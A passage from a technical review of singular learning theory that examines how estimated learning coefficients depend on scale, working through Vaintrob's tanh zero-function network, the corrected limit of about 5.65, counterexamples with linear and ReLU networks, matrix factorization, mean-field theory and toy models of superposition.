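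The explanation therefore works best for checkpoints where the remaining patterns are hard to learn from nearby parameters, and it doesn't cover checkpoints where the loss is falling quickly. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) found that estimates could become negative at critical points with a high loss, because a badly chosen step size let the sampler move to a different solution with a lower loss. Estimates may also be stable simply because a narrow Gaussian keeps the sampler from moving far downhill. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* reports stability "with sufficient localization".

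### Simplified data and a simplified landscape

Dmitry Vaintrob, whose work on varying the temperature Chen and Murfet cite, likes the paper but thinks that explaining scale dependence requires an effective theory of the parameter landscape, which would describe which features of the landscape matter at a given resolution. In his view, the paper instead coarsens the training signal by cutting off part of the loss, then studies the pure geometry of what remains.

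L^(χ) is an ordinary loss function, with its own effective coefficient at each t and its own limit. So even if λ̂ and λ̂^(χ) were identical, the estimate could still be far from the limiting coefficient of L^(χ). For example, curvatures of 1, 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶ could all come from a single common pattern in the data, and truncation would leave them unchanged. Vaintrob gives the example of a small network that learns to output zero for every input. The network's effective coefficient still changes with scale, although the target has no fine structure to remove.

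## A small network learning the zero function

Vaintrob chose the zero function to test singular learning theory in a case where it should do best. The network in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* has a singularity and a target with no structure, so the limiting coefficient is well defined and theorists can calculate it. Vaintrob argues that even here the coefficient stays far from its limit at any realistic amount of data. However, Vaintrob took the limit to be 64, and the correct value is about 5.65, which undermines part of the conclusion.

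The network has one input x, 128 hidden units and one output:

f(x) = Σ a_h tanh(b_h x)

It has no biases, so its 256 parameters are 128 hidden weights b_h and 128 output weights a_h. The inputs come from a standard normal distribution, and the correct output is always zero. If the outputs carry Gaussian noise of variance 1, the excess loss is half the mean squared output:

K = ½ E[f(x)²]

K is zero when every output weight is zero or every hidden weight is zero. Near the origin, where all the weights are zero, the lowest-order term of K is ½(Σ a_h b_h)² times the variance of the input. This term has degree four in the weights, so K has zero curvature in every direction at the origin.

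Vaintrob obtained a learning coefficient of 64 from the minima with zero output weights. At these minima, the loss can rise in 128 directions, each contributing at most 1/2. Vaintrob believed the extra degeneracy at the origin was too weak to lower the total.

### The loss as a sum of Hermite modes

Hermite polynomials are a standard set of building blocks for functions of a normally distributed input. The first four are 1, x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x. Any two of them are orthogonal, meaning that their product averages to zero when x is standard normal. If we rescale each polynomial to have a mean square of 1 and write c_k for the coefficient of the kth one in f, the cross terms vanish and the loss becomes

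K = ½ Σ c_k²

Each k is a mode of the network's output, unlike the data modes of Chen and Murfet, which describe the target. Because tanh is an odd function, only odd values of k appear.

For a single unit with both weights equal to 1, the first mode carries 93% of the mean squared output. How fast the rest shrink depends on tanh at complex inputs. Although tanh is smooth on the real line, it has poles, where it becomes infinite, and the nearest are at ±iπ/2. Wang and Zhang (2023), in *Convergence analysis of Hermite approximations for analytic functions*, prove that if a function is analytic in a strip around the real line and doesn't grow too quickly, its Hermite coefficients shrink exponentially in √k. A wider strip means faster shrinkage. In the scaling for standard normal inputs, the coefficients shrink roughly like exp(−ρ√k), where ρ is the distance to the nearest pole. With ρ = π/2,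 the squared coefficients shrink like

c_k² ~ exp(−π√k)

This is about 10⁻⁷ at k = 25 and 10⁻¹⁴ at k = 101. For a hidden weight b, the nearest pole is at distance π/(2|b|), so larger hidden weights make the high modes stronger.

Vaintrob computed the coefficients for random networks with hidden weights between −1 and 1 and found that they followed the predicted law. Vaintrob used Gauss–Hermite quadrature, which replaces the average over inputs with a weighted sum over a few well-chosen points. Reaching the same accuracy with random inputs would have required more samples than the largest existing training corpora contain.

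### How many modes matter at a given resolution

A mode affects the sampled distribution only if its contribution to the loss, multiplied by t, is not much smaller than 1. This limits λ(t). The bound below omits factors that don't grow with t, and its constants are a reconstruction from the pole distance.

1. Hold the hidden weights fixed at values between −1 and 1. The output is then linear in the output weights, and the loss is quadratic in them. With a standard normal prior on the output weights, the earlier formula for quadratic landscapes gives λ(t) = ½ Σ tν_i/(tν_i + 1), where ν_1 to ν_128 are the curvatures.

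2. Mode k contributes at most about exp(−π√k) to these curvatures. Multiplied by t, this is below 1 when k is above (log t)²/π².

3. Half of the remaining values of k are odd, so about (log t)²/(2π²) modes matter. Each adds at most one direction that the loss can confine, and each direction contributes less than 1/2.

4. The same limit applies to every choice of hidden weights in this range, so it also applies when the sampler averages over them.

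To leading order, then,

λ(t) ≤ (log t)²/(4π²)

and integrating over log t gives

F(t) ≤ (log t)³/(12π²)

In the limit, by contrast, the free energy grows like λ log t. The bound on the coefficient is 2.1 at t = 10,000 and doesn't reach 64 until t is about 10²², so Vaintrob concluded that the singularity becomes visible only with astronomical amounts of data. Vaintrob regards the low coefficient as good news, because it means a network can learn to output roughly zero from very little data.

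### The sampling experiment

The bound allows λ(t) to grow more slowly than (log t)², but Vaintrob conjectures that it grows as (log t)², up to a constant factor, if the relevant modes behave as independent degrees of freedom. To test this, Vaintrob ran a sampler at a range of temperatures and plotted the estimates so that quadratic growth in log t would appear as a straight line. The plot was roughly straight, and Vaintrob extrapolated the trend to the point where it would reach 64.

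Vaintrob adds that sampling at low temperatures is "notoriously finicky" and that the measurement could be flawed. The modes also may not be independent. At k = 25, the squared coefficient is about 10⁻⁷ for a unit with a hidden weight of 1 and about 10⁻¹⁴ for a unit with a hidden weight of 1/2. The few units with the largest hidden weights therefore dominate all the high modes, so constraints on different high modes overlap. The true growth could be slower than quadratic, and a plot like Vaintrob's would need to cover many orders of magnitude in t to show the difference.

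### The correct limit

Ben Gerraty, a doctoral student in singular learning theory at the University of Melbourne, wrote in reply to the post that the limiting coefficient is far below 64. Watanabe told Vaintrob the same by email. Vaintrob agreed and explained that the 64 came from misremembering the coefficient for analytic activation functions as half the width.

Aoyagi and Watanabe had published the exact value in 2005. As Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, restates it, a network of this kind with H hidden units has

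λ = (H + q² + q)/(4q + 2)

where q is the square root of H rounded down. For H = 128, q is 11 and λ = 260/46, or about 5.65. The coefficient is close to √H/2 for any large width, so it grows with the square root of the width instead of the width itself.

A scaling argument shows why the origin matters so much. Suppose that all the hidden weights are about t^(−s) in size, for some s ≥ 0. Confining 128 weights to this range multiplies the volume by t^(−128s), which adds 128s to the exponent. The coefficient of x^k in the network's output is proportional to Σ a_h b_h^k, and to keep the loss below 1/t each of these sums must be below about t^(−1/2). Small hidden weights already reduce the kth sum to about t^(−ks). If that isn't small enough, the output weights have to supply the rest, which adds 1/2 − ks to the exponent. The total is

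128s + Σ (1/2 − ks)

where the sum runs over odd k below 1/(2s), up to a maximum of 128 terms because there are only 128 output weights. At s = 0 the hidden weights don't shrink and the total is 128 × ½, or 64, which is Vaintrob's value. The lowest total is at s = 1/46, where eleven values of k still need help from the output weights. There it equals 128/46 + 11/2 − 121/46, or 5.65.

Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, turns this kind of calculation into a counting rule. The rule adds up the orders of the activation function's nonzero derivatives at zero, smallest first, until the sum reaches the number of hidden weights, here 128. For tanh the orders are 1, 3, 5 and so on, each used once. The first eleven sum to 121, and the remaining 7 is 7/23 of the next order, so the count is 11.30. Half of that is again 5.65. In general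 the rule gives only an upper bound, but for tanh networks with one input Kurumadani finds that it agrees with the known exact value.

The published results assume bounded inputs. They don't strictly apply to Vaintrob's network, because its inputs are normally distributed, which makes the Taylor series of the loss in the hidden weights diverge. But the scaling argument uses only the first dozen terms, so the limit should still be 5.65.

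The value of 64 does apply to a related network, in which the hidden weights stay fixed at random values and only the output weights are trained. Watanabe compares this network with one that trains both layers. With 128 hidden units, the expected excess loss from learning is about 64/n for the frozen network and 5.65/n for the fully trained one. The fully trained network has the lower excess loss, despite learning twice as many parameters, because its posterior can place probability near the origin. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, Watanabe gets 500,000/n for the frozen network and at most about 13,737/n for the fully trained one.

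Most individual minima of Vaintrob's network also have a local coefficient of 64. If all the output weights are zero and the hidden weights are nonzero and differ in absolute value, then in a small enough ball around such a minimum the loss behaves like a quadratic in the 128 output weights. The origin has the lower value, 5.65, which is the limit for the whole network because the global coefficient is the minimum of the local ones.

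### What the correction does to the data requirement

Replacing 64 with 5.65 lowers the resolution at which the bound reaches the limit from about 10²² to about 3 million. The table compares the leading-order bounds with the free energy that λ log t would predict for each value of the limit.

| t | Bound on λ(t) | Bound on F(t) | 5.65 × log t | 64 × log t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 0.5 | 0.8 | 26 | 295 |
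| 10⁴ | 2.1 | 6.6 | 52 | 589 |
| 10⁶ | 4.8 | 22 | 78 | 884 |
| 10⁸ | 8.6 | 53 | 104 | 1,179 |

A resolution of 3 million is achievable. It corresponds to about 50 million examples under Watanabe's rule, nβ = n/log n. The constants that the bound ignores could change this figure by a factor of ten or a hundred, and so could the range of the hidden weights. If the hidden weights can be as large as 2, the nearest pole is half as far away and the bound on λ(t) is four times as high, reaching 5.65 at t ≈ 1,800.

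Vaintrob replied to Gerraty that the correction doesn't affect the main point, because the mode count still limits the free energy up to some large amount of data. This is right at moderate resolutions. At t = 10,000, the bound on the free energy is 6.6, while λ log t with the correct λ is 52. If the ignored constants had the same effect as a hundredfold increase in t, the bound would still be only 22. One can make this rigorous using Watanabe's proof that averaging over the hidden weights never gives a higher expected free energy than fixing them at random values drawn from the prior.

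However, the bound no longer shows that the limit is out of reach. It gives a minimum resolution for reaching 5.65 but doesn't determine where λ(t) settles. The bound keeps rising past 5.65, so λ(t) could overshoot the limit and come back down much later. A late return is plausible because, in the scaling argument, the hidden weights shrink like t^(−1/46). This is a reduction of only 26% at t = 10⁶, and a tenfold reduction would take t = 10⁴⁶. The argument describes hidden weights close to zero, so it may not become accurate until t is enormous, even if λ(t) passes through 5.65 much earlier.

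The correction also changes how to read the sampling experiment. A quadratic curve that reaches 64 must pass 5.65, so on the network's true landscape the trend must eventually stop or reverse. But an estimate above 5.65 would not prove that the sampler had failed, because λ(t) can exceed its limit at a finite t.

The amount of data needed to reach the limit at other widths depends on the inputs. With normally distributed inputs and hidden weights between −1 and 1, the bound reaches √H/2 when t is about exp(4.4 H^(1/4)). Vaintrob's value of H/2 would have required a t of exp(4.4 H^(1/2)). At a width of 10,000, the correct limit is 50 and the bound reaches it near t = 2 × 10¹⁹, so wide networks still need a very large amount of data.

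For bounded inputs, the original conclusion holds up better. If the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, as in Watanabe's analysis, the natural building blocks are Legendre polynomials, and the squared coefficients shrink exponentially in k instead of √k. For tanh with hidden weights between −1 and 1, they shrink like exp(−2.47k). The same counting then gives

λ(t) ≤ (log t)/9.9

This bound is only 1.4 at t = 10⁶ and doesn't reach 5.65 until t is about 10²⁴. In this version of the problem, a network with 256 parameters would be far from its limit of only 5.65 with any dataset anyone could collect. Vaintrob mentions a similar example with inputs on a circle, where the shrinkage is also exponential in k.

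The figure of 10²² also applies to the original network with frozen hidden weights between −1 and 1, because its limit is 64. Watanabe's proof for that network contains the same sum over curvatures as the quadratic formula, with the sample size n in place of t. Some of the curvatures of a tanh network are so small that no practical n would bring the sum close to 64.

### Networks whose coefficient doesn't grow with width

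Gerraty was inclined to accept Vaintrob's argument for tanh, but objected to a broader claim in the post, that the choice of analytic activation function makes no essential difference. The argument depends on the limiting coefficient growing with the width. In some networks the coefficient doesn't grow, and then there is no reason for the data requirement to grow either.

Gerraty's first counterexample is a linear network with one hidden layer. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives a formula for the coefficient of such networks. It implies that without biases, the coefficient is half the product of the number of inputs and the number of outputs, provided the hidden layer has at least as many units as there are inputs and outputs combined. With 10 inputs and 5 outputs, the coefficient is 25 whether the network has 100 hidden units or a million.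 If a softmax then turns the outputs into probabilities, only the differences between outputs matter. This effectively removes one output, so the coefficient falls to 20.

We can test this by removing tanh from Vaintrob's network. The output becomes x Σ a_h b_h, and the limiting coefficient is 1/2 at any width. For fixed hidden weights, the only nonzero curvature is Σ b_h², which is about 128 if the weights are standard normal. The quadratic formula then gives λ(t) = 0.496 at t = 1, which is within 1% of the limit. At the same resolution, the tanh network's coefficient has barely begun to approach its limit.

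Vaintrob agreed that linear networks have a much lower coefficient. The post had already listed highly symmetric tasks on linear models as an exception, so this counterexample contradicts its general wording more than its intended claim. Vaintrob added that an activation function with a sparse Taylor series, in which most powers of x are missing, would also have a low coefficient. Kurumadani's rule shows why, since the remaining powers are higher and the rule gives a lower coefficient for higher powers. If the only powers are x, x⁴, x⁹, x¹⁶, ..., the rule gives at most 3.4 at width 128, and this bound grows like the cube root of the width.

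The second counterexample uses ReLU, which outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. ReLU isn't analytic, so Vaintrob's claim as worded doesn't cover it, but ReLU networks are far more common in practice than linear ones. Aoyagi groups the hidden units by which inputs activate them, and shows that the coefficient is a sum of linear-network coefficients, one for each group. The sum can stay constant as the width grows if the number of groups doesn't increase. With biases, each unit can switch on at a different input, so the number of groups can increase with the width.

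With one input and no biases, the hidden units form only two groups. Units with positive hidden weights respond to positive inputs, and units with negative hidden weights respond to negative inputs. Each group contributes 1/2, so the coefficient is 1 at any minimum where both signs occur. If we replace tanh with ReLU in Vaintrob's network and use standard normal weights, λ(t) is already above 0.99 at t = 100.

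Strictly, the limit for this whole ReLU network is 1/2, because only one group exists when all 128 hidden weights have the same sign. That region makes up a fraction 2⁻¹²⁷ of the prior and contains most of the low-loss volume only when the tolerance is below about 10⁻⁷⁵. At every scale an experiment could reach, the correct value for this network is 1.

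## Whether neural networks reach the limit

Both sides of this dispute accept Watanabe's theorem that, for a fixed network and data distribution, the limiting coefficient describes Bayesian learning accurately once the sample is large enough. They disagree about whether the sample sizes people use are anywhere near that large. Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning, but not the thermodynamic theory* that for realistic networks they usually aren't, because exact singularities are fragile and networks have very many parameters.

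Daniel Murfet, one of the mathematicians who introduced the local learning coefficient, considers the accuracy of the asymptotic formula an empirical question. Murfet says the formula has worked surprisingly well at small sample sizes in a toy model, but leaves open whether it is useful for networks and datasets as large as those used in language modeling.

### Small changes that remove a singularity

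Vaintrob's argument from instability generalizes the example of w⁴ with a tiny quadratic term. Loss functions with a degenerate minimum form a set of measure zero among all loss functions, so any mismatch between an idealized singular loss and the real one will almost certainly give an ordinary quadratic minimum. Real networks have many such mismatches. They may approximate a polynomial with sigmoids, and they store numbers to finite precision. If the argument is right, the strict limit for a real network is close to d/2, the value for a regular model.

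The exception is flatness that comes from an exact symmetry of the architecture. In a ReLU network, doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights never changes the output, whatever the data. Each independent continuous symmetry leaves one direction flat and lowers the coefficient by 1/2. The reduction is usually small, as it is for these three solutions, which have no other degeneracy:

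| Solution | Parameters | d/2 | Symmetries | Limiting coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagon in a toy model of superposition | 18 | 9 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Two-layer network for addition modulo 53 | 162,816 | 81,408 | 1,024 | 80,896 |
| 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 100, as a product of two thin matrices | 200,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives a formula for generic solutions of a network with squared activations. The modular addition value comes from this formula, applied here to a network with 1,024 hidden units.

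Estimates for trained networks are far lower. Lau and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,863,690 parameters on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and obtained estimates of about 1,000. Accounting for the rescaling symmetries lowers d/2 to about 931,000. If the instability argument applies to this network, that is the strict limit, and the estimates are roughly 0.1% of it.

However, some degeneracy survives small changes even without a symmetry. If a ReLU unit is inactive on every input by a clear margin, it stays inactive when the weights or the data change slightly, so its weights stay exactly free. Other degeneracy is as fragile as Vaintrob says. For example, the weights attached to a pixel that is black in every image stop being free if that pixel is grey in even one image.

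A more general reply is that an approximate singularity can still determine measurements over a wide range of scales. The earlier bound on free energies implies that an idealized singular loss within δ of the true loss is accurate while t is well below 1/δ. The approximation is useful only if the singular model is also near its own limit, which requires t to be above some threshold. If the threshold is 10⁴ and δ is 10⁻⁸, the singular model's coefficient describes the real network from about t = 10⁴ to t = 10⁷, even if the network's strict limit is d/2. If δ is 10⁻⁴, there is no such range. Vaintrob accepts that useful ranges can exist and asks which networks have them.

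### A matrix with no gap in its singular values

Watanabe's expansion holds the number of parameters fixed while the sample size grows. Modern networks have millions or billions of parameters, and the terms that the expansion leaves out can grow with that number. Vaintrob says that in the worst case the required sample size is exponential in some power of the parameter count, but concedes that many complex systems behave much better than their worst case. Vaintrob gives two examples to show that the problem arises in practice.

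One example is the factorization of a matrix M into a product AB with a narrow inner dimension, which is a simplified model of LoRA. If some of M's singular values are exactly zero, the loss is singular and the theory predicts a reduced coefficient. In trained networks, according to Vaintrob, most of a weight matrix's singular values approximately follow a power law, with the ith one proportional to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. Most of them are small, but Vaintrob says that treating the small ones as zero fails at every sample size and gives even the wrong growth rate for the free energy. Vaintrob does not include the derivation.

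A rough calculation shows what goes wrong. Let M be a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with 100 nonzero singular values, i^(−0.4) for i from 1 to 100, and let A and B have inner dimension 100. The loss is half the sum of the squared entries of AB − M, and the prior is wide. For a target of exact rank r, Aoyagi's formula for linear networks gives

λ = (100 + r)(3,900 − r)/8

The predicted coefficient is 48,750 for rank 0, about 72,200 for rank 50 and 95,000 for rank 100. If we treat every singular value after the 50th as zero, we get the rank-50 value.

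At resolution t, the sampled products AB fluctuate around M, and the fluctuations have singular values of about √(1,000/t). A singular value of M has little effect on the samples until it exceeds this level. The largest exceeds it near t = 1,000, the 50th near t = 22,900, the 51st near t = 23,200 and the last near t = 39,800. There is no resolution at which the first 50 clearly affect the samples and the rest have a negligible effect, so the coefficient climbs from about 48,750 to 95,000 without levelling off at 72,200.

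The singular approximation works when there is a gap between the large and small singular values. If the first 50 singular values were 1 and the others 0.001, the smaller group would have little effect on the coefficient until t was near 10⁹. The coefficient would stay close to 72,200 from about t = 10⁵ to t = 10⁸, although its limit would still be 95,000.

This supports Vaintrob's claim that no singular model describes the power-law matrix. It doesn't support the idea that the true limit is exponentially far away, because the coefficient is close to 95,000 once t is well above 40,000. High dimension does delay the limit, but in proportion to the width of the matrix rather than exponentially. A single number as small as the last singular value, 0.16, would stand out from noise of variance 1/t at t = 40, and the width of the matrix raises the required t by a factor of 1,000.

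Vaintrob also mentions two ways to defend the singular prediction. The part of the spectrum that doesn't follow the power law might matter most, or matrix factorization might be a poor model of how networks learn.

### Modular addition and mean-field theory

Vaintrob's other example is a network that learns to add numbers modulo a prime. Such networks often show grokking, in which test accuracy stays low long after the network has fitted its training data and then suddenly improves. Vaintrob relies on a mean-field theory, an approximation in which each neuron responds only to the average behaviour of the others.

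The description matches the theory of Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*. They analyse networks that noisy gradient descent has brought to equilibrium, where the distribution of weights is a Bayesian posterior with a Gaussian prior. Their approximation has these steps:

1. They replace the joint posterior over the hidden layer with independent copies of a single distribution, one copy per neuron.

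2. This distribution determines the hidden layer's average kernel, which measures how similarly the neurons respond to two inputs.

3. The kernel determines the network's average prediction and therefore its remaining error.

4. The remaining error in turn shapes the distribution for each neuron, so they solve for all of these quantities together.

The solutions fall into three phases. With little data, every neuron's weights fluctuate around zero. With more data, some neurons specialize in a feature of the task while the weights of the others still fluctuate around zero. With still more, all the neurons specialize. For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues reduce the problem to one equation in one unknown and locate the transition analytically.

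They also study a network that learns a cubic function of D inputs with H hidden neurons. There the transition depends on the combination

u = n²σ_a² / (σ⁴DH)

where σ² is the noise variance and σ_a² sets the prior variance of the output weights. For one choice of cubic function, specialization begins at u ≈ 30.2. The theory becomes exact as n, D and H grow together with u fixed, whereas Watanabe's limit fixes D and H and lets only n grow. Both can be correct, and the question is which one better approximates a given finite network.

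According to Vaintrob, the mean-field free energy is, to leading order, the number of neurons times an integral over the neuron distribution. No singularity determines this integral and, unlike a learning coefficient, it need not be rational. Vaintrob adds that, in an idealized version, the result holds for any sample size below an exponential in the number of neurons.

A much simpler model shows how this can happen. Take 1,000 weights with standard normal priors and the loss

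K = ½(average of w_i² − 4)²

A perfect fit constrains only one quantity, the average squared weight, so λ = 1/2. Under the prior, this average is close to 1. Raising it to 4 requires the weights to behave like draws from a normal distribution with variance 4, which adds ½(4 − 1 − log 4) = 0.807 to the free energy per weight, or 807 in total. At t = 10⁶, the free energy is about 812, while λ log t is only 6.9. The logarithmic term doesn't reach 807 until t is about 10⁷⁰¹.

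The effective coefficient approaches its limit much sooner. It rises to about 250 near t = 125, falls to 7.5 at t = 10⁴ and is 0.57 at t = 10⁶. So at t = 10⁶ an LLC estimate would be close to the limiting coefficient, even though that coefficient accounts for less than 1% of the free energy. A mean-field free energy is therefore a good reason not to approximate a wide network's free energy by λ log n. To show that LLC estimates are also far from the limit, we need the slope of the mean-field free energy. Vaintrob says the theory predicts this slope for modular addition too, but doesn't give its value.

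*A Basin-Selection Perspective* tests the singular prediction on the same kind of network. Its formula for the limiting coefficient is H(3p − 1)/2, where H is the number of hidden units and p is the prime, and its estimates grow linearly with both. But Vaintrob's reading of the mean-field theory, in which each neuron has a fixed number of effective degrees of freedom, also implies linear growth with H, so that result can't distinguish the two theories.

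The estimates also can't confirm the size of the coefficient. Every run used nβ = 30 and γ = 5. With these settings, an estimate of 80,896 would require the samples' average loss to be about 2,700 above the checkpoint's, but a network that always outputs zero has a loss of only about 0.5 per example. *A Basin-Selection Perspective* therefore interprets its estimates only up to an unknown scale factor.

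Even where the singular approximation fails, the simplest mean-field theory may not be an accurate replacement. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) compared such a theory with two-layer networks trained by SGLD. The basic version predicted roughly when the networks would start to learn features, but it greatly underestimated how much their generalization then improved. The theory matched the learning curves only after the researchers added a mechanism by which the networks increasingly favour the relevant inputs.

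### The toy model of superposition

The toy model that Murfet cites is small enough that theory can be compared with the full posterior. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* studies a network whose task is to compress six inputs into two numbers and reconstruct the inputs from those numbers. Only one input is nonzero at a time. Each input has a two-dimensional weight vector, and in the main low-loss solutions these vectors point to the corners of a regular polygon. The hexagon solution represents all six inputs, and the pentagon solution represents only five.

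The hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and a learning coefficient of 8.5. The pentagon has a higher loss, 0.06874, but its coefficient is only 7, because the ignored input's two weights and bias can vary freely. The paper approximates the free energy of each as nL + λ log n + c, and takes the constant c from the prior density at the polygon. The hexagon's free energy minus the pentagon's is then

−0.02055n + 1.5 log n + 2.75

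This is zero at n = 601. The posterior should therefore favour the pentagon below about 600 examples and the hexagon above.

To check this, the researchers sampled the posterior with the No-U-Turn sampler, a standard method for small models. For each sample size, they generated ten datasets and drew 3,000 posterior samples per dataset. They then classified each sample by the number of corners its weight vectors formed and the number of positive biases. The switch from pentagon to hexagon occurred between 600 and 700 examples. Below about 400 examples, the classification became unreliable, and the paper warns against giving much weight to any agreement in that range.

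This is good evidence that the formula can predict which solution dominates at a few hundred examples. The close numerical match is weaker evidence because it depends on the constant. Without the 2.75, the predicted switch is at n = 445. The constant also omits the curvature at each polygon and the prior probability that the pentagon's free parameters cover. Either could move the prediction by hundreds of examples.

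The paper also defines the loss inconsistently. Its log likelihood is minus half the squared error, but the losses in its formula are the full squared error. If the sampler used the likelihood as written, the same calculation would predict a switch near n = 1,320, and the omitted constants would have to account for the difference.

The model has only 18 parameters, so it doesn't address Vaintrob's concern about high dimension. Its degeneracy is also exact. If two inputs were sometimes nonzero together, the ignored input's weights could affect the reconstruction of the others, and the pentagon's limiting coefficient could rise to as much as 8. If this happened rarely enough, the switch at a few hundred examples would hardly change, so here a slightly wrong singular model would still make useful predictions.

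### Deep linear networks

The deep linear networks of Lau and colleagues are a better test of high dimension. The 545 randomly generated networks had 2 to 40 hidden layers and from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. The smaller networks had datasets of 100,000 examples, giving an nβ of about 8,700, and the larger ones had a million, giving about 72,400. Each weight matrix had a 50% chance of being reduced to a random lower rank, which made many of the networks more degenerate.

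The estimates closely matched Aoyagi's coefficients even when Lau and colleagues started the sampler from parameters found by SGD instead of the true parameters. The largest networks had about 100 times as many parameters as training examples, so a large parameter count doesn't by itself prevent estimates from reaching the limiting coefficient.

Two features of the design made the limit easier to reach. When a network had reduced rank, the missing singular values were exactly zero, so no small corrections could disturb the singularity. The inputs also ranged from −10 to 10, which made the loss about 33 times as steep as it would be with inputs of variance 1. The test was also not fully blind, because Lau and colleagues tuned the sampler separately for each range of sizes, following guidelines they had developed largely on deep linear networks.

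The results are therefore compatible with Vaintrob's matrix example, where the problem arises because the singular values have no gap. Repeating the experiment with power-law singular values would test that example directly. Aoyagi's formula would still give the exact limit, and experimenters could check whether the estimates ever level off at the value for a truncated matrix.

### Learning capacity against sample size

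Chen and colleagues measured the learning capacity (N² times the rate at which the test loss falls) of ordinary nonlinear networks at different sample sizes N. To estimate the test loss at one sample size, they trained 100 networks on different subsets of the data and with different random seeds. They repeated this at about 15 sample sizes, fitted a smooth curve and differentiated it. At the largest sample sizes they found these capacities:

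| Network | Dataset | Weights | Capacity | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 | 0.8% |
| LeNet | MNIST | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 | 0.5% |
| AllCNN | CIFAR-10 | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 | 1.7% |
| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 | 1.9% |
| RNN | WikiText-2 | 13,480,817 | 5,777 ± 1,151 | 0.04% |
| LSTM | WikiText-2 | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 | 0.1% |

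The image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, had 50,000 examples, and the text dataset, WikiText-2, had two million. The capacity levelled off at large sample sizes for every network except AllCNN and the LSTM. It also levelled off at small sample sizes, where different architectures trained on the same data had about the same capacity.

The upper plateau could be the limiting coefficient, but the evidence is weak. Chen and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, which levels off at both ends by construction. They obtained similar estimates from a polynomial, but constrained it so that the capacity could never fall as N grew. The uncertainties for the two MNIST networks are also nearly as large as the estimates.

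The test loss can also be used to check whether the plateau is the limit. If the capacity stays at C as data is added, the test loss can fall by at most C/N. For the Wide-ResNet, C/N is 0.12 and the test loss was 0.43, so the loss could never fall below about 0.31, even with unlimited images. If more data would bring the loss below that, the capacity has to rise again and the plateau is not the limit. The instability argument also implies a later rise in capacity, since half the number of weights is about 149,000.

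Experiments on artificial data suggest even more strongly that measured capacities are not limits. Chen and colleagues trained the same fully connected architecture on labels from a fixed random network, but varied how quickly the variance of the inputs declined from one direction to the next. The capacity was 1,117 ± 221 at the slowest rate of decline and 70 ± 19 at the fastest. In principle, the strict limit shouldn't depend on this rate as long as every direction has some variance, because the same changes to the weights leave the network's function unchanged whatever the rate. The sixteenfold difference is easier to explain if directions with tiny variance affect the loss too little to add to the measured capacity at 50,000 examples.

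This is only indirect evidence about LLC estimates, because the capacity and λ(t) need not match at a finite scale. But it shows that dependence on scale also occurs outside solvable examples.

### Plateaus and jumps

*Memorization generalization in practice* predicts plateaus in the effective coefficient, one for each group of similarly efficient circuits (a network's internal mechanisms). As the temperature rises, the sampled networks should stop using circuits, starting with those that reduce the loss least for their complexity, and the coefficient should jump from one plateau to the next each time a group drops out.

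In the matrix example, a gap between two groups of singular values produced a long plateau, while singular values that followed a power law produced a steady climb. By analogy, a network with a few circuits of very different efficiency could plausibly have plateaus, and one whose circuits vary smoothly in efficiency probably would not.

The choice of estimator also affects whether the plateaus are visible. Suppose we sample freely from only the pentagon and hexagon in the superposition model, with the hexagon's loss as the reference. Below the switch, the samples stay near the pentagon, where the extra loss of 0.02055 adds 0.02055t to the mean-based estimate. This estimate would therefore have no plateau below the switch. It would rise from 9.1 at t = 100 to 17.3 at t = 500, then fall to 8.5 above the switch. A constant extra loss does not affect the variance-based estimate, which would show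 both plateaus, at about 7 below the switch and 8.5 above it, with a narrow peak of about 37 where the two polygons are equally likely.

Localization can hide the jump completely. A sampler that starts at the hexagon with a tight Gaussian may never reach the pentagon, even at temperatures where the full posterior strongly favours the pentagon. Its estimate would then stay near 8.5 even though the correct value for the whole landscape had changed.

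The modular addition estimates in *A Basin-Selection Perspective* don't test the prediction, because they all use the same temperature. Vaintrob says that LLC estimates in the regimes of interest don't level off even approximately as singular learning theory predicts, but gives no measurements to support this. Modular addition would suit a direct test, since earlier work has identified the Fourier-based circuits that trained networks use. An experimenter could vary nβ at a fixed γ, look for jumps, and check whether the samples on the high-temperature side of each jump have lost a specific circuit.

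## Comparing checkpoints of one training run

The estimated learning coefficient can change between checkpoints even when the limiting coefficient stays the same. During training, the loss may become steeper, a fixed temperature may select a different loss tolerance, and the checkpoint may move closer to a minimum. Each of these can change the gap between the estimate and its limit. If the gap were constant, even a large one wouldn't matter for tracking changes between checkpoints.

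### When the loss becomes steeper

If the excess loss at every nearby parameter becomes c times as large between two checkpoints, the new λ(t) equals the old λ(ct) and the limit stays the same, as with a change of units. The landscape with curvatures 1, 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶ and γ = 1 has a limiting coefficient of 1.5 and an estimate of 0.75 at t = 1,000. Multiplying all three curvatures by ten raises that estimate to 0.96. Someone tracking this network would probably conclude that it had become more complex, even though the limit is still 1.5.

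Steepening the loss uniformly by a factor c is equivalent to multiplying t by c. This can multiply the estimate by at most c, because λ(t) is t times the mean excess loss, and the mean excess loss never rises with t. Where λ(t) is flat, the steepening has no effect. If the curvatures follow the power law i⁻², the estimate grows like √t, so a fourfold steepening doubles it.

Further training can also flatten the loss, which can lower the estimated learning coefficient even if the network computes its answers in the same way as before. When a classifier is confidently right about an example, its cross-entropy loss on that example is about e^(−z), where z is roughly the margin by which the correct answer's score exceeds the others. Adding 2.3 to every margin therefore makes the loss about ten times as flat.

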